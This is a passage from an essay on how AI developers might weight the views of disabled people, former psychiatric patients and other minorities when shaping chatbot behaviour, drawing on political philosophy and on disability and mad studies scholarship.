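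*Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), a fact sheet compiled by the disability-rights group Not Dead Yet, cites a 1994 study in which 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency staff expected to rate theirs that highly if they became quadriplegic. A developer that asked only emergency staff how a chatbot should talk to a newly paralysed user might well build one that treats the user's life as a tragedy.

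People may use the scale differently, so one person's "good" is another's "bearable", but *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that this cannot be the main explanation. Healthy people who imagine a disability concentrate on what they would lose and underestimate how far people adapt. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the motor neurone disease ALS, proposes another explanation. When asked about quality of life, its interviewees described the good things they could still experience and treated their impairments as given. If so, a person who gives a high rating may still have complaints, and a developer should ask about problems separately.

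*An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites other research in which becoming disabled reduced people's well-being and mental health, for some over the long term. Surveys taken at a single point in time can miss such changes.

#### Have satisfied people merely adapted?

Some philosophers and economists discount people's favourable reports about their lives as adaptive preferences, meaning that people have lowered their hopes to fit what they can get. The standard example is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, adults with Down syndrome rated their lives higher than their caregivers did. The review suggests a similar explanation, that they may have had fewer experiences to compare their lives with. But it also suggests that caregivers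 compared those lives with their own, which is not a neutral standard.

Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, objects to this reasoning in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). Critics who call a disabled person's contentment adaptive have usually already assumed that disability is bad, since nobody asks whether a happy person has merely adapted to good health. The same reasoning would also discredit the many gay people who are glad to be gay in a hostile society, where they face fewer options and more obstacles, but few philosophers would now dismiss their gladness as mere adaptation. Replying to two critics, Barnes (2016) adds that they overlook what is distinctive about discussing a marginalised group.

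Barnes has a good answer to anyone who dismisses disabled people's testimony out of hand, but that testimony doesn't settle every question about disability. A deaf woman can be the best authority on whether she values her life as a deaf person without being an authority on whether deafness leaves most people worse off. People who are content can also still have a claim to help. A wheelchair user who has arranged a happy life around an inaccessible town centre may still have a right to a ramp. If disabled users are satisfied with a chatbot, its developer should believe them and still fix the button that their screen readers can't detect.

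### Stakes

The second argument is based on how much people have to lose, regardless of what they know. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. They start from the idea that institutions should give equal consideration to everyone's interests. If one option would ruin one person's life and the other would mildly inconvenience two people, equal votes let the two outvote the one. In their view, equal votes are right in national elections only because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them.

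Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, describe three people voting on three questions. Each question matters enormously to a different one of them and hardly at all to the other two. If the other two are mildly opposed each time, everyone loses on the question they care about most when votes are equal, but wins on it when votes are weighted by each person's stake. Angell and Huseby conclude that weighting votes this way gives people more control over their own lives.

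Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes by people's interests, so neither strong feelings nor expertise entitles anyone to a larger vote. Experts may persuade others with good reasons, but their technical knowledge gives them no right to represent other people's interests. A former patient could therefore have a strong claim to speaking time because of what she knows, and a separate claim to a larger vote because of how the decision may affect her.

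Stakes also vary by question. Someone who may be in crisis next month has more at stake than most people in how a chatbot responds to suicidal users, but not in how it formats recipes. A person who recovered from mental illness 20 years ago and never uses chatbots may have less at stake in crisis responses than a lonely teenager who has never seen a psychiatrist, and recruiting by diagnosis or psychiatric history would miss that teenager.

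Votes proportional to stake would not always let the minority win. In the checklist example, 90 people with a stake of 1 each would outvote 10 former patients with a stake of 4 each, by 90 votes to 40. Averaging everyone's values would give the same result.

Defenders of one person, one vote worry that a developer would have to judge how much each participant stands to gain or lose, when the developer itself has a large stake in the result. Companies that build products on the chatbot could also claim that millions of dollars depend on its behaviour. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that stakes concern human flourishing, not narrow financial interests. Angell and Huseby add that control over one's life matters more to people who have little of it, so a small group of poor people could outweigh a billionaire. Both replies are sensible, but a developer would need to compare different people's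 lives precisely to apply them.

The political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca avoid part of this difficulty by giving everyone the same total voting power and letting each person divide it among the decisions that affect them. A developer could give each participant 100 points to spread over 20 questions, without needing to ask who had been in hospital. If the 90 others spread their points evenly, they put 5 each on the checklist, or 450 in total. If the ten former patients each put 60 on it, they have 600 and win.

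Angell and Huseby reject this proposal as an ideal because a person affected by many decisions has to spread the same number of points more thinly, but they acknowledge it may be easier to implement. It also poses a problem for a developer because people choose where to put their points, so a zealot with nothing at stake could put all 100 on a question about somebody else's life.

Some people with large stakes cannot easily vote on their own behalf. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest that everyone above a publicly defensible threshold of competence should have a full share of power. For people below it, trustees should use whatever share those people cannot use themselves. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suspect modern societies are too paternalistic towards people with milder cognitive disabilities. They also think taking the vote from prisoners is usually unjustified, since prisoners still have stakes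 in political decisions. A developer following their approach would recruit adults with mild learning disabilities directly and look for someone to speak for users with advanced dementia.

### Past exclusion

People may also deserve a stronger voice because others have wrongly refused to listen to them. Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes two ways of wronging people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice, as when a nurse dismisses a psychiatric patient's complaint about a broken rib as a symptom of mental illness. In hermeneutical injustice, a group has had little part in shaping society's concepts, so its members lack the ones they need to make sense of their own experience.

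Fricker's main example of the second is Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University whom a senior academic repeatedly groped. When Wood left her job and applied for unemployment benefits, she had no name for her reason for leaving. Women who met to discuss such experiences later settled on the term "sexual harassment". Chamberlain points out that women from various walks of life, not professional philosophers, did this work together, and that they began by trusting one another's sense that something was wrong.

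A developer can repeat both wrongs without intending to. If clinicians have long discounted what patients say, they may also discount it when they write guidelines. If patients have no agreed word for what a checklist does to them, a survey whose only options are "unhelpful", "rude" and "unsafe" will not record it. Reserving extra places for former patients could give them enough time together to describe the problem, and could make it harder for others to dismiss one person's account as eccentric.

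The philosopher Olúfémi O. Táíwò warns that reserved places often go to the wrong people. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he describes a journalist who offered to hand him a story because he is Black, although neither of them had grown up in the kind of poor community it concerned. He writes that if he had, they would probably never have been on the phone together. Táíwò calls the wider problem elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members take control of its agenda and resources. A place for "a person with a psychiatric history" may likewise go to a confident graduate with a quiet room and a good laptop. Quotas can also reduce people to a category. Other participants may want a panel's bipolar member to give her opinion only on bipolar disorder, and expect her to speak for everyone who has it.

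A developer can reduce both problems by recruiting people who have had particular experiences. "People who have been detained in a psychiatric hospital in the past five years" describes something that happened to someone and leaves them free to disagree about what it meant. The developer still has to reserve places for people without laptops, or the most advantaged former patients will fill them.

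Táíwò prefers to build new institutions. His example is Flint, Michigan, where residents reported discoloured, bad-smelling tap water within a month of the city's switch to a new source in 2014. Officials insisted that the water was safe, so residents worked with scientists, distributed sample kits to neighbours and showed that an official report was fraudulent. Years later, Michigan agreed to a $600 million settlement. Táíwò remarks that residents needed the lead out of their water and did not need anyone to understand how being poisoned felt.

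A developer could follow this example by paying a patients' organisation to run its own tests, giving it access to the model and to an independent researcher, and committing to respond publicly to the findings. This would do more to remedy past exclusion than giving tenfold weight to patients' answers to the developer's own questions. Past exclusion is a good reason to believe people and let them set the agenda, but it gives no basis for calculating how much extra weight their answers should get.

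### Priority to the worse off

The fourth argument concerns benefits. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a view, now usually called prioritarianism, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. John Rawls held that social and economic inequalities are just only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Unlike maximin, prioritarianism allows a large enough benefit to better-off people to outweigh a small loss to the worst off.

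Priority can change the decision about the checklist. Suppose that without it the 90 other users are at a welfare level of 10 and the ten former patients are at 5. The checklist raises each of the 90 to 11 and lowers each former patient to 1. Total welfare rises by 50. A prioritarian first puts each level through a function that makes gains at the bottom count for more, such as the natural logarithm, and then adds up the results:

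gain to the others = 90 × (ln 11 − ln 10) ≈ 8.6

loss to the former patients = 10 × (ln 5 − ln 1) ≈ 16.1

The loss is now larger than the gain, so the developer should drop the checklist. With the square root, which gives less priority to the worse off, the gain is 13.9 and the loss is 12.4, so the developer should keep it, though by a small margin. Choosing the function means making a moral judgment about how much priority worse-off people deserve, and surveying people's welfare can't settle that.

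In this calculation, former patients get the result they want without extra votes. The developer needs accurate information about how the checklist affects them, which may be a reason to recruit more of them, but the developer could then make the decision itself. Giving priority to a group's interests doesn't require giving its members more votes. Rawls, for example, gave the least advantaged priority in the distribution of income and wealth, but gave every citizen the same basic political liberties, including an equal vote.

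Someone who wants to turn priority into power needs another premise, such as that people protect their own interests better than anyone else would. Brighouse and Fleurbaey show how the step could work. For a choice between options x and y, they give person i a vote of size

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

where I measures how well the option serves the person's interests and f is a function like the logarithm. They prove that if everyone votes according to their interests, the winner is always the option with the higher prioritarian total. The organisers need to know only the size of each person's stake, and the vote reveals which side each person is on.

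Angell and Huseby object that people do not always vote that way. A disadvantaged voter might support a politician whose policies make him worse off, and the voter would then get an even larger vote at the next election. They also object that the scheme builds one theory of justice into the voting rules before anyone has voted on it. A developer that used this formula would likewise decide how much priority the worse off deserve before hearing from participants who disagree.

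Their third objection is weaker. They say that someone slightly worse off than justice requires would outvote someone whose whole life plan depends on the decision, even if it barely affected the first person. But the formula gives anyone barely affected by the decision a vote close to zero, unless the priority is extreme.

Steingrüber and Baum find it plausible that people who have a say will avoid rules that disadvantage them, and that experts' biases might otherwise hurt some groups. But they think supporters of public participation must show that it leaves people better off and deal with cases where people seem to vote against their own interests. To compare participation with expert choice, a chatbot developer could have former patients and clinicians separately choose a crisis response, then see which response leads more users to seek help.

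Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question adding up people's preferences, which may not track their welfare. They recommend that affected people negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays, such as that of a good assistant. One version draws on contractualism, which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under this version, a single former patient with a serious objection could hold up a proposal that 99 people mildly liked. The others would have to justify the proposal to her, which is different from giving her vote more weight.

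The disability paradox, that many disabled people report a good quality of life, also complicates the argument from priority. If these reports are reliable, a developer can't give these people's welfare priority on the grounds that their lives are miserable. If the developer dismisses the reports, it gives up much of the argument from knowledge. The best solution is to specify in what respect people are worse off. Someone can be happy and still be poor, at unusual risk from a chatbot's mistakes, or unable to use it at all.

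### Extreme values

None of this shows that rare values deserve extra influence because they are rare. A developer hears a view when it lets someone state it in their own words, learns from the view when it changes its own beliefs about the world in response, and gives the view weight when it lets it count towards what the chatbot does. The developer can take one of these steps without taking the next.

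A developer may learn something useful from violent extremists. Someone who has recruited for an armed group could explain which questions recruits ask a chatbot, and whether a blunt refusal confirms their belief that society despises them. Former members may be more reliable, since they have less reason to mislead. The developer could interview ten such people and rewrite the chatbot's refusals without counting their ratings. If it instead made extremists 100 of its 1,000 annotators and weighted everyone equally, they would have a tenth of the votes on how the chatbot talks about the people they want to hurt.

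The arguments from stakes and from past exclusion don't give an extremist a stronger claim. Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of their principle must filter out interests in harming others. Fricker's testimonial injustice requires prejudice, and a listener who distrusts a man's account of an ethnic group because the man wants to kill its members is not prejudiced against him. But the filter should exclude only interests in harming others, since an extremist has the same interest as anyone else in a chatbot that keeps his medical questions private. Governments also call peaceful opponents extremists, so a developer should ask what someone wants to do to others before accepting the label.

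People with little empathy are a different case, because they don't necessarily want to hurt anyone. They may keep promises, obey the law and hold ordinary opinions about chatbots. Their own welfare counts fully, and they might notice when a chatbot uses sympathy as a sales technique that works on other people. They may be poor judges of how much a cold reply would hurt a grieving user, just as emergency staff were poor judges of life with quadriplegia. A developer therefore has reason to rely on them less for that question, but no reason to exclude them from the others.

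The case for trusting a disabled person's testimony is strongest when she describes her own life. Her views on how a chatbot should treat other people need the same defence as anyone else's. An extremist's distinctive demands are all about how other people should be treated, so the argument for believing a disabled person about her own life doesn't support them.

### Including everyone

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to include everyone without endorsing people's current wishes. A very powerful AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed. He wanted to include all of humanity, partly so that programmers could not impose their own values and partly so that nobody would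 have a motive to fight over whose wishes counted.

Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and he wanted it to be easier to block an action than to start one. A rule like that would help former patients who hate the checklist. It could also let a determined minority of extremists block something good, though getting their own programme adopted would be much harder.

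Supporters hope that better information would remove most extreme values. That is plausible for someone who hates a group because of a false rumour, but less so for a person without empathy, who may already know that a victim is suffering. If the process gives such people only facts, some of them may want the same things as before. Adding empathy would require someone to decide in advance what an improved person feels.

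Some participants in online discussions of the proposal have therefore asked whose extrapolated wishes they would trust. One suggested that being free of trauma, and psychologically typical in certain respects, may matter more for good outcomes than how moral a person seems now. That standard would exclude many of the people oversampling is meant to reach. But the participants were discussing which single person's wishes to risk following, and a trait that would be alarming in a sole ruler is much less alarming in one of eight billion people consulted. The claim about trauma is also untested, since nobody has extrapolated anyone's wishes. Babies and animals are a harder case because they have so few settled views about how the world should go that whoever carries out the extrapolation would have to supply most of the answer.

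A developer can't carry out all of Yudkowsky's procedure, but it can try a small part. It could ask 1,000 people whether a chatbot should show the checklist, let them read accounts from former patients and from people the checklist helped, and ask again. If most of them change their minds, the former patients will have influenced the result without any extra votes. If opinions remain divided, the developer will know that missing information was not the only cause of the disagreement.

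## What do disability and mad studies scholars object to?

Hospitals, charities and universities have collected accounts from former patients for decades, and some of the people who gave them have since become scholars and written about the experience. They object to the terms on which institutions ask for these accounts, though few want institutions to stop asking. An AI developer that recruited more former patients on the same terms would repeat the problem on a larger scale.

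### Where the objections come from

Doctors have traditionally treated disability as a defect in a person's body or mind. The social model of disability separates the impairment, such as being unable to walk, from the disability, which society creates, for example by putting up a building with stairs and no ramp. A British group, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, set out the idea in 1976. Rose and Beresford (2024), in *PPI in psychiatry and the problem of knowledge*, add that disabled people had been using research in their campaigns since the late 1960s. They had little reason to trust other people's research, since one team had concluded that they would always be "social parasites". Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Cripping AI*, illustrate the model with Martha's Vineyard, an American island where everyone once used sign language and the people who seemed disabled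 were those who couldn't sign.

Mad studies grew out of protests by psychiatric patients, and many of its scholars have reclaimed the insult "mad". Gold and Rembis (2025), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on mad methods, trace the field to groups such as Portland's Insane Liberation Front (1970) and Vancouver's Mental Patients Association (1971). The Canadian collection *Mad Matters* (2013) helped turn it into an academic field that builds on first-hand experience and disputes the view that madness is a biological illness. Its scholars have long objected to the social model of disability because it takes the impairment for granted. A wheelchair user who asks for a ramp agrees that she can't walk, but many mad people deny that anything is wrong with their minds. Others think that poverty or violence caused their distress, which makes it hard to separate an impairment from what society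 did to them.

In survivor research, people who have been through the psychiatric system investigate it themselves. Sweeney (2016), in *Why Mad Studies Needs Survivor Research and Survivor Research Needs Mad Studies*, dates the field's formal beginnings in Britain to around the end of the twentieth century, when two national charities set up survivor-led programmes. Survivor researchers choose questions that matter to survivors and mostly use qualitative methods such as interviews. They explain how their own history affects their work instead of claiming to be detached. Mad studies also includes allies who have never been patients, among them some psychiatrists.

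### The average as the standard

People who recruit unusual participants often call them outliers, the statistical term for data points far from the rest. Analysts sometimes delete outliers as errors, so calling people outliers can suggest that they are errors too. AI Now Institute (2019) points out that the concept of "normal" has historically made disabled bodies and minds seem deviant. Goethe-Institut's *On Being an Outlier* connects such thinking to eugenics and objects that AI's supporters also dismiss the people AI harms as outliers, as though the harm were a fluke.

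A developer could use a different word and still judge people against the same standard. *What Is the Point of Fairness?* (2019) criticises the assumption that a system is unfair to disabled people only because it was badly implemented, and that more representative data and better handling of outliers will fix it. Suppose a company uses a model to reject job applicants who make little eye contact on video. Adding more autistic people to the training data may help the model tell autism from nervousness, but nobody will have asked why eye contact should matter.

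Tang and colleagues give examples of how such standards get into data. Developers often test sign-language systems against recordings of interpreters, many of whom are hearing people with sign as a second language. In a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China, fewer than 10% could fully understand the interpreting on television, which usually follows Chinese grammar. A developer who recruited many more deaf signers but kept the interpreters' version as the correct answer would mark the deaf signers wrong. Similarly, many navigation systems for blind people treat the widest open space as the best route, although blind people often find their way by the objects that such a route avoids.

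Researchers can use distance from the average to find faults in a model without treating the people far from it as faulty. *Centering the Margins* (2023) draws on disability studies and deliberately searches for text about people whose demographic attributes are far from the norm. Models that detect toxic language did worse on this text, with squared errors up to 70.4% larger. The objection is therefore a good reason to let disabled people question the rating guidelines, but it isn't a reason against recruiting more disabled people.

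### People as warning instruments

Treviranus's description of disabled people as "stress testers" implies that developers should value them for the faults they detect. Skorburg, O'Doherty and Friesen (2024), in *Persons or Data Points?*, reject a similar attitude in mental health research. They argue that accepting the erasure of patients' voices for the sake of more accurate predictions treats people as instruments and is incompatible with respect for persons. They also warn that listing how patients improve research tends to hide the ethical reasons for involving them. People who will live with the results of research may have a right to take part in it even if they don't improve it.

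Wanting someone's help is not disrespectful in itself, since hospitals also want nurses for what they can do. But a developer that includes disabled people only for their help may drop them once it has a cheaper way to find faults. In Smith and colleagues' study, disabled raters preferred an AI's notes on ableist language to notes from other disabled people. Such a developer could take that result as a reason to stop paying disabled reviewers. The result would not weaken the case for including them if the developer thought they had a right to a say in how the chatbot describes them.

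A developer that cares only about detecting faults may also repair them only when the repair helps the majority. Treviranus doesn't argue for this. In the same talk, at a workshop of W3C, the body that sets web standards, she says that ignoring people at the edge hurts both them and society as a whole. But the harm to society is the more attractive reason to a company with a budget, and it doesn't justify fixing a problem that only one blind user has.

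Finding faults is also work. Tang and colleagues use "crip labor" (from another reclaimed insult) for the often hidden effort that disabled people put into making things usable. For example, disabled users often have to supply recordings or pictures before a speech or image system can adapt to them. A developer that asks the same 50 former patients to test every new model's crisis responses would make similar demands on them. Paying them well would be fairer, but they might still prefer that the developer fix the faults they have already reported.

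### Who keeps the decisions

Some scholars and activists accuse institutions of extraction, which means taking people's painful testimony and leaving them with no more power than before. In 2025 the National Survivor User Network, a British organisation of people with experience of mental distress, published a member's essay, *Can There Be a Lived Experience "Community"*. It calls lived experience "institutional currency" and argues that institutions welcome tidy stories but exclude people who criticise psychiatry as a tool of state control. It adds that taking part requires time and financial security, so the participants are overwhelmingly white and middle class. Black people and migrants, whom psychiatrists disproportionately detain and medicate by force, rarely shape the discussion.

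The essay has no figures on how common any of this is, but it identifies a problem that a quota might miss. A developer could fill every place reserved for former patients and still hear only from those whose stories it finds comfortable. The author calls for people to build their own spaces and doesn't want more invitations to "white-led tables".

Rose and Beresford, who write as survivors, explain how extraction can happen without anyone intending it. British health research funders spent heavily on patient and public involvement (PPI) and required applicants to show how they would involve patients. Survivors hoped "involvement" would give them power over research and services, while officials used the word to mean something closer to market research, in which a provider listens to its customers. Rose and Beresford accept that nobody deliberately deceived the survivors, because the programme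 never promised them that power.

They blame research methods for much of the failure. Medical funders put systematic reviews and randomised trials at the top of their ranking of evidence and leave out participatory research, so the studies survivors wanted to run were less likely to get funded. Survivors could advise on a drug trial but couldn't replace it with a study of housing. They also couldn't challenge the assumption that madness is a medical matter, which Rose and Beresford say nobody questioned in involvement meetings. The main national programme's chief activity shrank to writing plain-English summaries of research, and the programme later closed.

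One example is a review of stories about recovery from mental illness. The researchers consulted an advisory group of people with lived experience but did not involve it in analysing the papers. According to Rose and Beresford, the researchers also assumed that recovery is a good thing and ignored the writing of activists who describe people as "unrecovered".

Rose and Beresford also object to whose criticism gets heard. For decades, survivors said that biological psychiatry had failed them, and professionals mostly dismissed them as complaining patients, an example of epistemic injustice. Thomas Insel, who spent 13 years at the US National Institute of Mental Health, later said that roughly $20 billion of research there had not "moved the needle" on suicide or recovery. Rose and Beresford think such statements from prominent psychiatrists can unsettle the profession, but the same points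 from patients did not.

Whether involvement failed depends on its purpose. Skorburg and colleagues cite reviews that found it improved recruitment and made studies more relevant to patients. In one review, service users who conducted interviews may have drawn out criticism of services that other interviewers would have missed. These benefits go mainly to the research, whereas Rose and Beresford wanted survivors to have more control over their lives.

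A developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it recruits 300 former patients to choose the wording of a message that tells users the chatbot is alerting the police. Those who think the chatbot should never alert the police can only pick the gentlest version, and the developer can then announce that former patients helped design the feature. Recruiting 3,000 would make the announcement more impressive but still give none of them a way to object to the alerts.

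### From testimony to data points

Skorburg and colleagues use an example to show how researchers can end up at least two steps away from the experience they want to understand. A patient tells a psychologist what social anxiety is like, and the psychologist writes a summary, perhaps days later. Researchers then combine the summary with notes on many other patients to predict who will return to hospital, and the patient's account becomes one string of numbers among many.

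They make the same criticism of a study that looked for signs of depression in nearly 44,000 photographs from 166 Instagram users. The model used features such as average colour and brightness as a proxy for the photographs, and the photographs as a proxy for a person's state of mind. Participants had no chance to say whether the result described them. Even the questionnaires researchers use to measure depression focus on symptoms and often leave out things that may matter more to patients, such as side effects, friendships or housing.

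Skorburg and colleagues discuss mental health research, but training chatbots on ratings has similar steps. For example, a former patient who remembers the night when staff detained her might read a response with a checklist of warning signs and choose the other response. Training the reward model on her choice makes the chatbot show the checklist slightly less often. Her click at least expresses her own judgment, whereas in a study that Skorburg and colleagues describe, researchers predicted students' depression using data from a campus WiFi network and stressed that this took no effort from the students. But the click doesn't record her reason, and she would have made the same choice if she had merely found the checklist boring.

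A developer still needs numbers to learn how many users the checklist drives away. Removing detail can also protect people, which is why clinicians often leave sensitive facts out of shared records. Skorburg and colleagues accept a role for machine learning in mental health research, but they want researchers to weigh its benefits against the loss of patients' voices, especially where research has harmed the group before.

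Software can preserve some of what people say. *Elevating the Perspective of People with Lived Experience of Extreme Distress*, part of a report on digital technology in mental health care, describes CommonGround, a program for clinic waiting rooms. Patricia Deegan, a psychologist who draws on her own experience as a patient, developed it. Before an appointment about medication, a peer worker invites patients to prepare a report for the doctor, which can include their aims and values in their own words. An AI developer could likewise keep participants' explanations with their ratings, then show participants the rule inferred from both and ask whether it matches what they meant.

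### Recruiting by diagnosis

A developer that advertises for "people with schizophrenia" assumes that schizophrenia is a distinct condition that some people have. Many mad studies scholars dispute this. Rose, Cresswell and Kitanaka (2021), in *Critical qualitative research on 'madness'*, object that researchers treat diagnoses as "natural kinds", categories that exist in nature whether or not anyone has named them. Tang and colleagues add that even professionals disagree about many diagnostic frameworks, and that some clinicians now prefer to start from a person's needs and experiences.

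Critics have some reason to distrust psychiatric diagnoses. The American psychiatric manual listed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973, and in the era of slavery a doctor could diagnose "drapetomania" in enslaved people who ran away. Skorburg and colleagues cite the complaint that service users have never been among the manual's decision-makers. Recruiting by diagnosis therefore lets psychiatrists decide who may speak as a critic of psychiatry. It also misses people who hear voices but reject the diagnosis, and they may experience a chatbot that urges them to see a doctor very differently from people who accept the diagnosis.

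Rose and colleagues recruited differently for EURIKHA, a project led by people who had used mental health services. They looked for people who were developing their own analysis of their lives and circumstances, whatever their diagnosis. They started with people who were well known or whom they already knew, then followed recommendations until they had listed more than 300 people and organisations. Their paper draws on 48 interviews. This recruitment method suited a study of new ideas, but a developer that copied it would hear mostly from activists and their contacts.

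Some people in mad studies also defend diagnoses. Gold and Rembis point out that a label can help people understand themselves, find others like them, or get leave from work. Trans people often need a diagnosis of gender dysphoria to get hormones or surgery, whether or not they believe they have a disorder. One contributor to the journal issue, a Black mother, describes how a diagnosis gave her access to support groups, where she also encountered racism and surveillance.

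Recruiting people by experience, such as hearing voices or having been detained, avoids most of the difficulty. Official statistics often count diagnoses instead, so a developer may lack a reliable population figure for weighting the answers. But some do count experiences, such as SAMHSA's figure for adults who have had serious thoughts of suicide, with or without a diagnosis.

### Disagreements inside the fields

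Mad studies faces its own complaints about exclusion. In North America, "consumer" often means someone who uses mental health services and wants to improve them, while many people who call themselves "survivors" want to abolish those services. In *Monopolized Madness*, Procknow identifies as a schizoaffective consumer, thinks madness has both biological and social causes, and argues that mad studies scholars claim to include consumers but treat them as dupes of psychiatry.

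To test this, Procknow searched three edited collections and hundreds of journal articles from 2013 to 2023 for authors who stated how they identified. Only two, including Procknow, identified solely as consumers. Authors may keep such details private, and the search covered only work in English, but the count still suggests that a developer looking for patients' views in mad studies would find few from people who are broadly content with their treatment.

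Harris (2025), in *From Tension to Cross-Constituency Solidarity*, agrees that consumers are missing but doubts that survivors usually keep them out on purpose. Consumers may see no place for themselves in a field that mostly opposes psychiatry. Harris proposes a coalition in which each side keeps its own strategy and doesn't try to convert the other. This might work for a political movement, but a developer still has to decide whether its chatbot should recommend a psychiatrist, and the two sides may disagree about that.

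Race divides these fields too. Sweeney reports that white survivors have conducted much of Britain's survivor research, while Black survivors' projects have received less money and attention, even though Black people face particular discrimination in psychiatric care. The EURIKHA team planned a global study, but its members disagreed so strongly about race and the Global South that they couldn't agree on a single background paper. Gold and Rembis describe activists in India who work with mad studies scholars but don't call themselves mad, because the term depends on a relationship with Western psychiatry that they don't share.

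Members of an organisation tend to share its outlook, so a developer could recruit separately from survivor groups, consumer groups and organisations led by Black patients, then report where they disagree instead of averaging their views.

### Speaking for other people

Rose and Beresford write that people who have not experienced madness and psychiatry's response to it are "not in position to pontificate on the subject". They reject the argument that anyone can comment as an expert because anyone might one day become ill. They also don't equate ordinary emotional pain with a long period in the psychiatric system, though they admit that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

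Their rule excludes many people who now speak for patients, but it leaves open which former patient may speak for the others. A white professional who was detained once doesn't know from that experience what detention is like for a homeless man whom the police bring in every winter. Rose and Beresford partly answer this by valuing knowledge that survivors work out together, since people who compare experiences can notice what they share and where they differ. A developer could ask a group for its considered position and for the objections of members who disagree.

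The rule is hardest to apply to people who don't use speech. Deaf signers have a full language, and a developer can hire deaf researchers who use it, but Tang and colleagues warn against relying on user feedback alone. Many deaf people have put up with poor interpreting all their lives. They may treat a bad signing avatar as one more style to learn to understand, and so rate it higher than it deserves.

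Other people use neither speech nor sign. Tang and colleagues write that AI developers tend to overlook gaze and gesture as forms of communication, and note growing recognition that autistic people's repetitive movements can carry meaning. A researcher could watch whether a nonspeaking man returns to a talking app or pushes it away. This would show whether he likes the app, but probably not whether he would want it to report a conversation to his doctor.

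Someone else may have to interpret his wishes on that question. A speaking autistic adult may know how unbearable a crowded room can be, but may never have depended on other people to guess his or her wishes. His mother may have watched his reactions for 30 years, but she has her own reasons to want a report sent to the doctor. A strict version of Rose and Beresford's rule would prevent her, and perhaps anyone, from speaking for him.

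Tang and colleagues describe an interpreter who worked with John Lee Clark, a Deafblind activist. The interpreter had no professional training and held strong opinions, but Clark considered him the best because his descriptions were direct enough for Clark to judge for himself what was happening in the room. This suggests a better approach for developers, who could ask two people who know the nonspeaking man to describe separately what he does and what they think it means. If the two disagree, the developer should record the man's view as unknown rather than choose the more convenient account.

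### What people lose when nobody asks them

Leaving people out also causes problems. *Elevating the Perspective* describes a review by Piers Gooding and Timothy Kariotis of 132 papers on algorithmic tools for online mental health care. Only four appeared to involve people with lived experience in any substantial way. In *The Absence of Psychiatric C/S/X Perspectives in Academic Discourse* (C/S/X stands for consumer, survivor and ex-patient), Robyn Brown and Nev Jones say that one consequence of leaving such people out of American academic work is a more biomedical approach. If developers respond to the charge of extraction by consulting none of these people, clinicians and engineers will make the decisions alone.

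Many service users also want influence. In one survey cited by Skorburg and colleagues, 90% agreed that service users have a fundamental right to take part in mental health research as researchers. People who answer surveys about research may be more interested in it than others, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that patients would rather be left alone.

In *Using artificial intelligence to address mental health inequalities*, a University of Strathclyde study, Morgan and Cogan (2024) asked people with mental health conditions directly about AI. Their findings come from ten members of an English organisation run by people with such conditions. A mental health professional and three peer researchers with relevant experience of their own first held interviews and a workshop, which also included four people from a technology company. The team used the results to make a film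 presented as a news broadcast from 2042. Six members of the organisation then watched it and discussed how to make the future more inclusive.

The researchers grouped what participants said into four themes: who holds power, growing social divisions, what it means to be human, and having a voice. Participants worried about automated decisions, the cost of keeping up with technology and the loss of human contact, though one stressed how much good technology had done. One participant, Pete, thought AI might learn to detect when someone was going into crisis, and said what mattered to him was the choice "whether you let it in or not". Others wanted to influence technology through activism or by working with technology companies as well as health services.

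The sample was small, and the professional on the team recruited participants through existing contacts. Six participants were White British, one was Black British and three didn't give their ethnicity. Members of an organisation that already campaigns may be unusually keen to have a say. The paper's subtitle refers to "co-creating machine learning algorithms", but participants discussed AI and did not build any algorithms. The study shows that some people with mental health conditions want influence over AI and can say what they would do with that influence, but it can't show how many do.

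Practical arrangements also affected how the team shared the work. Time and money initially limited the peer researchers' part in the analysis, and the professional did the first coding with specialist software. The peer researchers preferred not to use the software, so the team switched to working by hand and shared the later analysis more equally.

### Consultation, co-design and control

Developers can give participants different amounts of power. In a consultation, people comment and the institution decides. When the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, was developing an app for people who use mental health services, its service-user advisers raised serious concerns. According to *Elevating the Perspective*, they feared that companies and government agencies, including the criminal justice system, might get users' data. Their concerns led the charity to halt the app indefinitely,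 but only because it chose to listen.

In co-design, people help to make the thing itself. This matters for datasets of stuttered speech, for example. For one German dataset, 37 people who stutter supplied recordings, and students who don't stutter labelled them. For another, researchers added artificial stutters to recordings of fluent speakers. By contrast, *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) describes a project in which people who stutter helped to write the guidelines for labelling such speech. Guidelines limit what every later annotator can record, so a few people who help to write them may have more influence than hundreds who follow them.

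People who control the agenda also decide which problem to work on. Members of Users and Survivors of Psychiatry in Kenya run a support network on an ordinary messaging service, with eight administrators and more than 200 members. They help one another through crises, meet in person and raise money for members in financial trouble. Members can say in advance what support they would want in a crisis, but they don't have to. The network is independent of Kenya's mental health system and receives no funding.

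| Objection | Consultation | Co-design | Control over the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average is the standard | Advisers can criticise the standard | Participants can rewrite it | The group sets its own |
| People matter only for what they detect | Not answered | Partly answered, since they also shape the repair | Answered, since the work serves their own aims |
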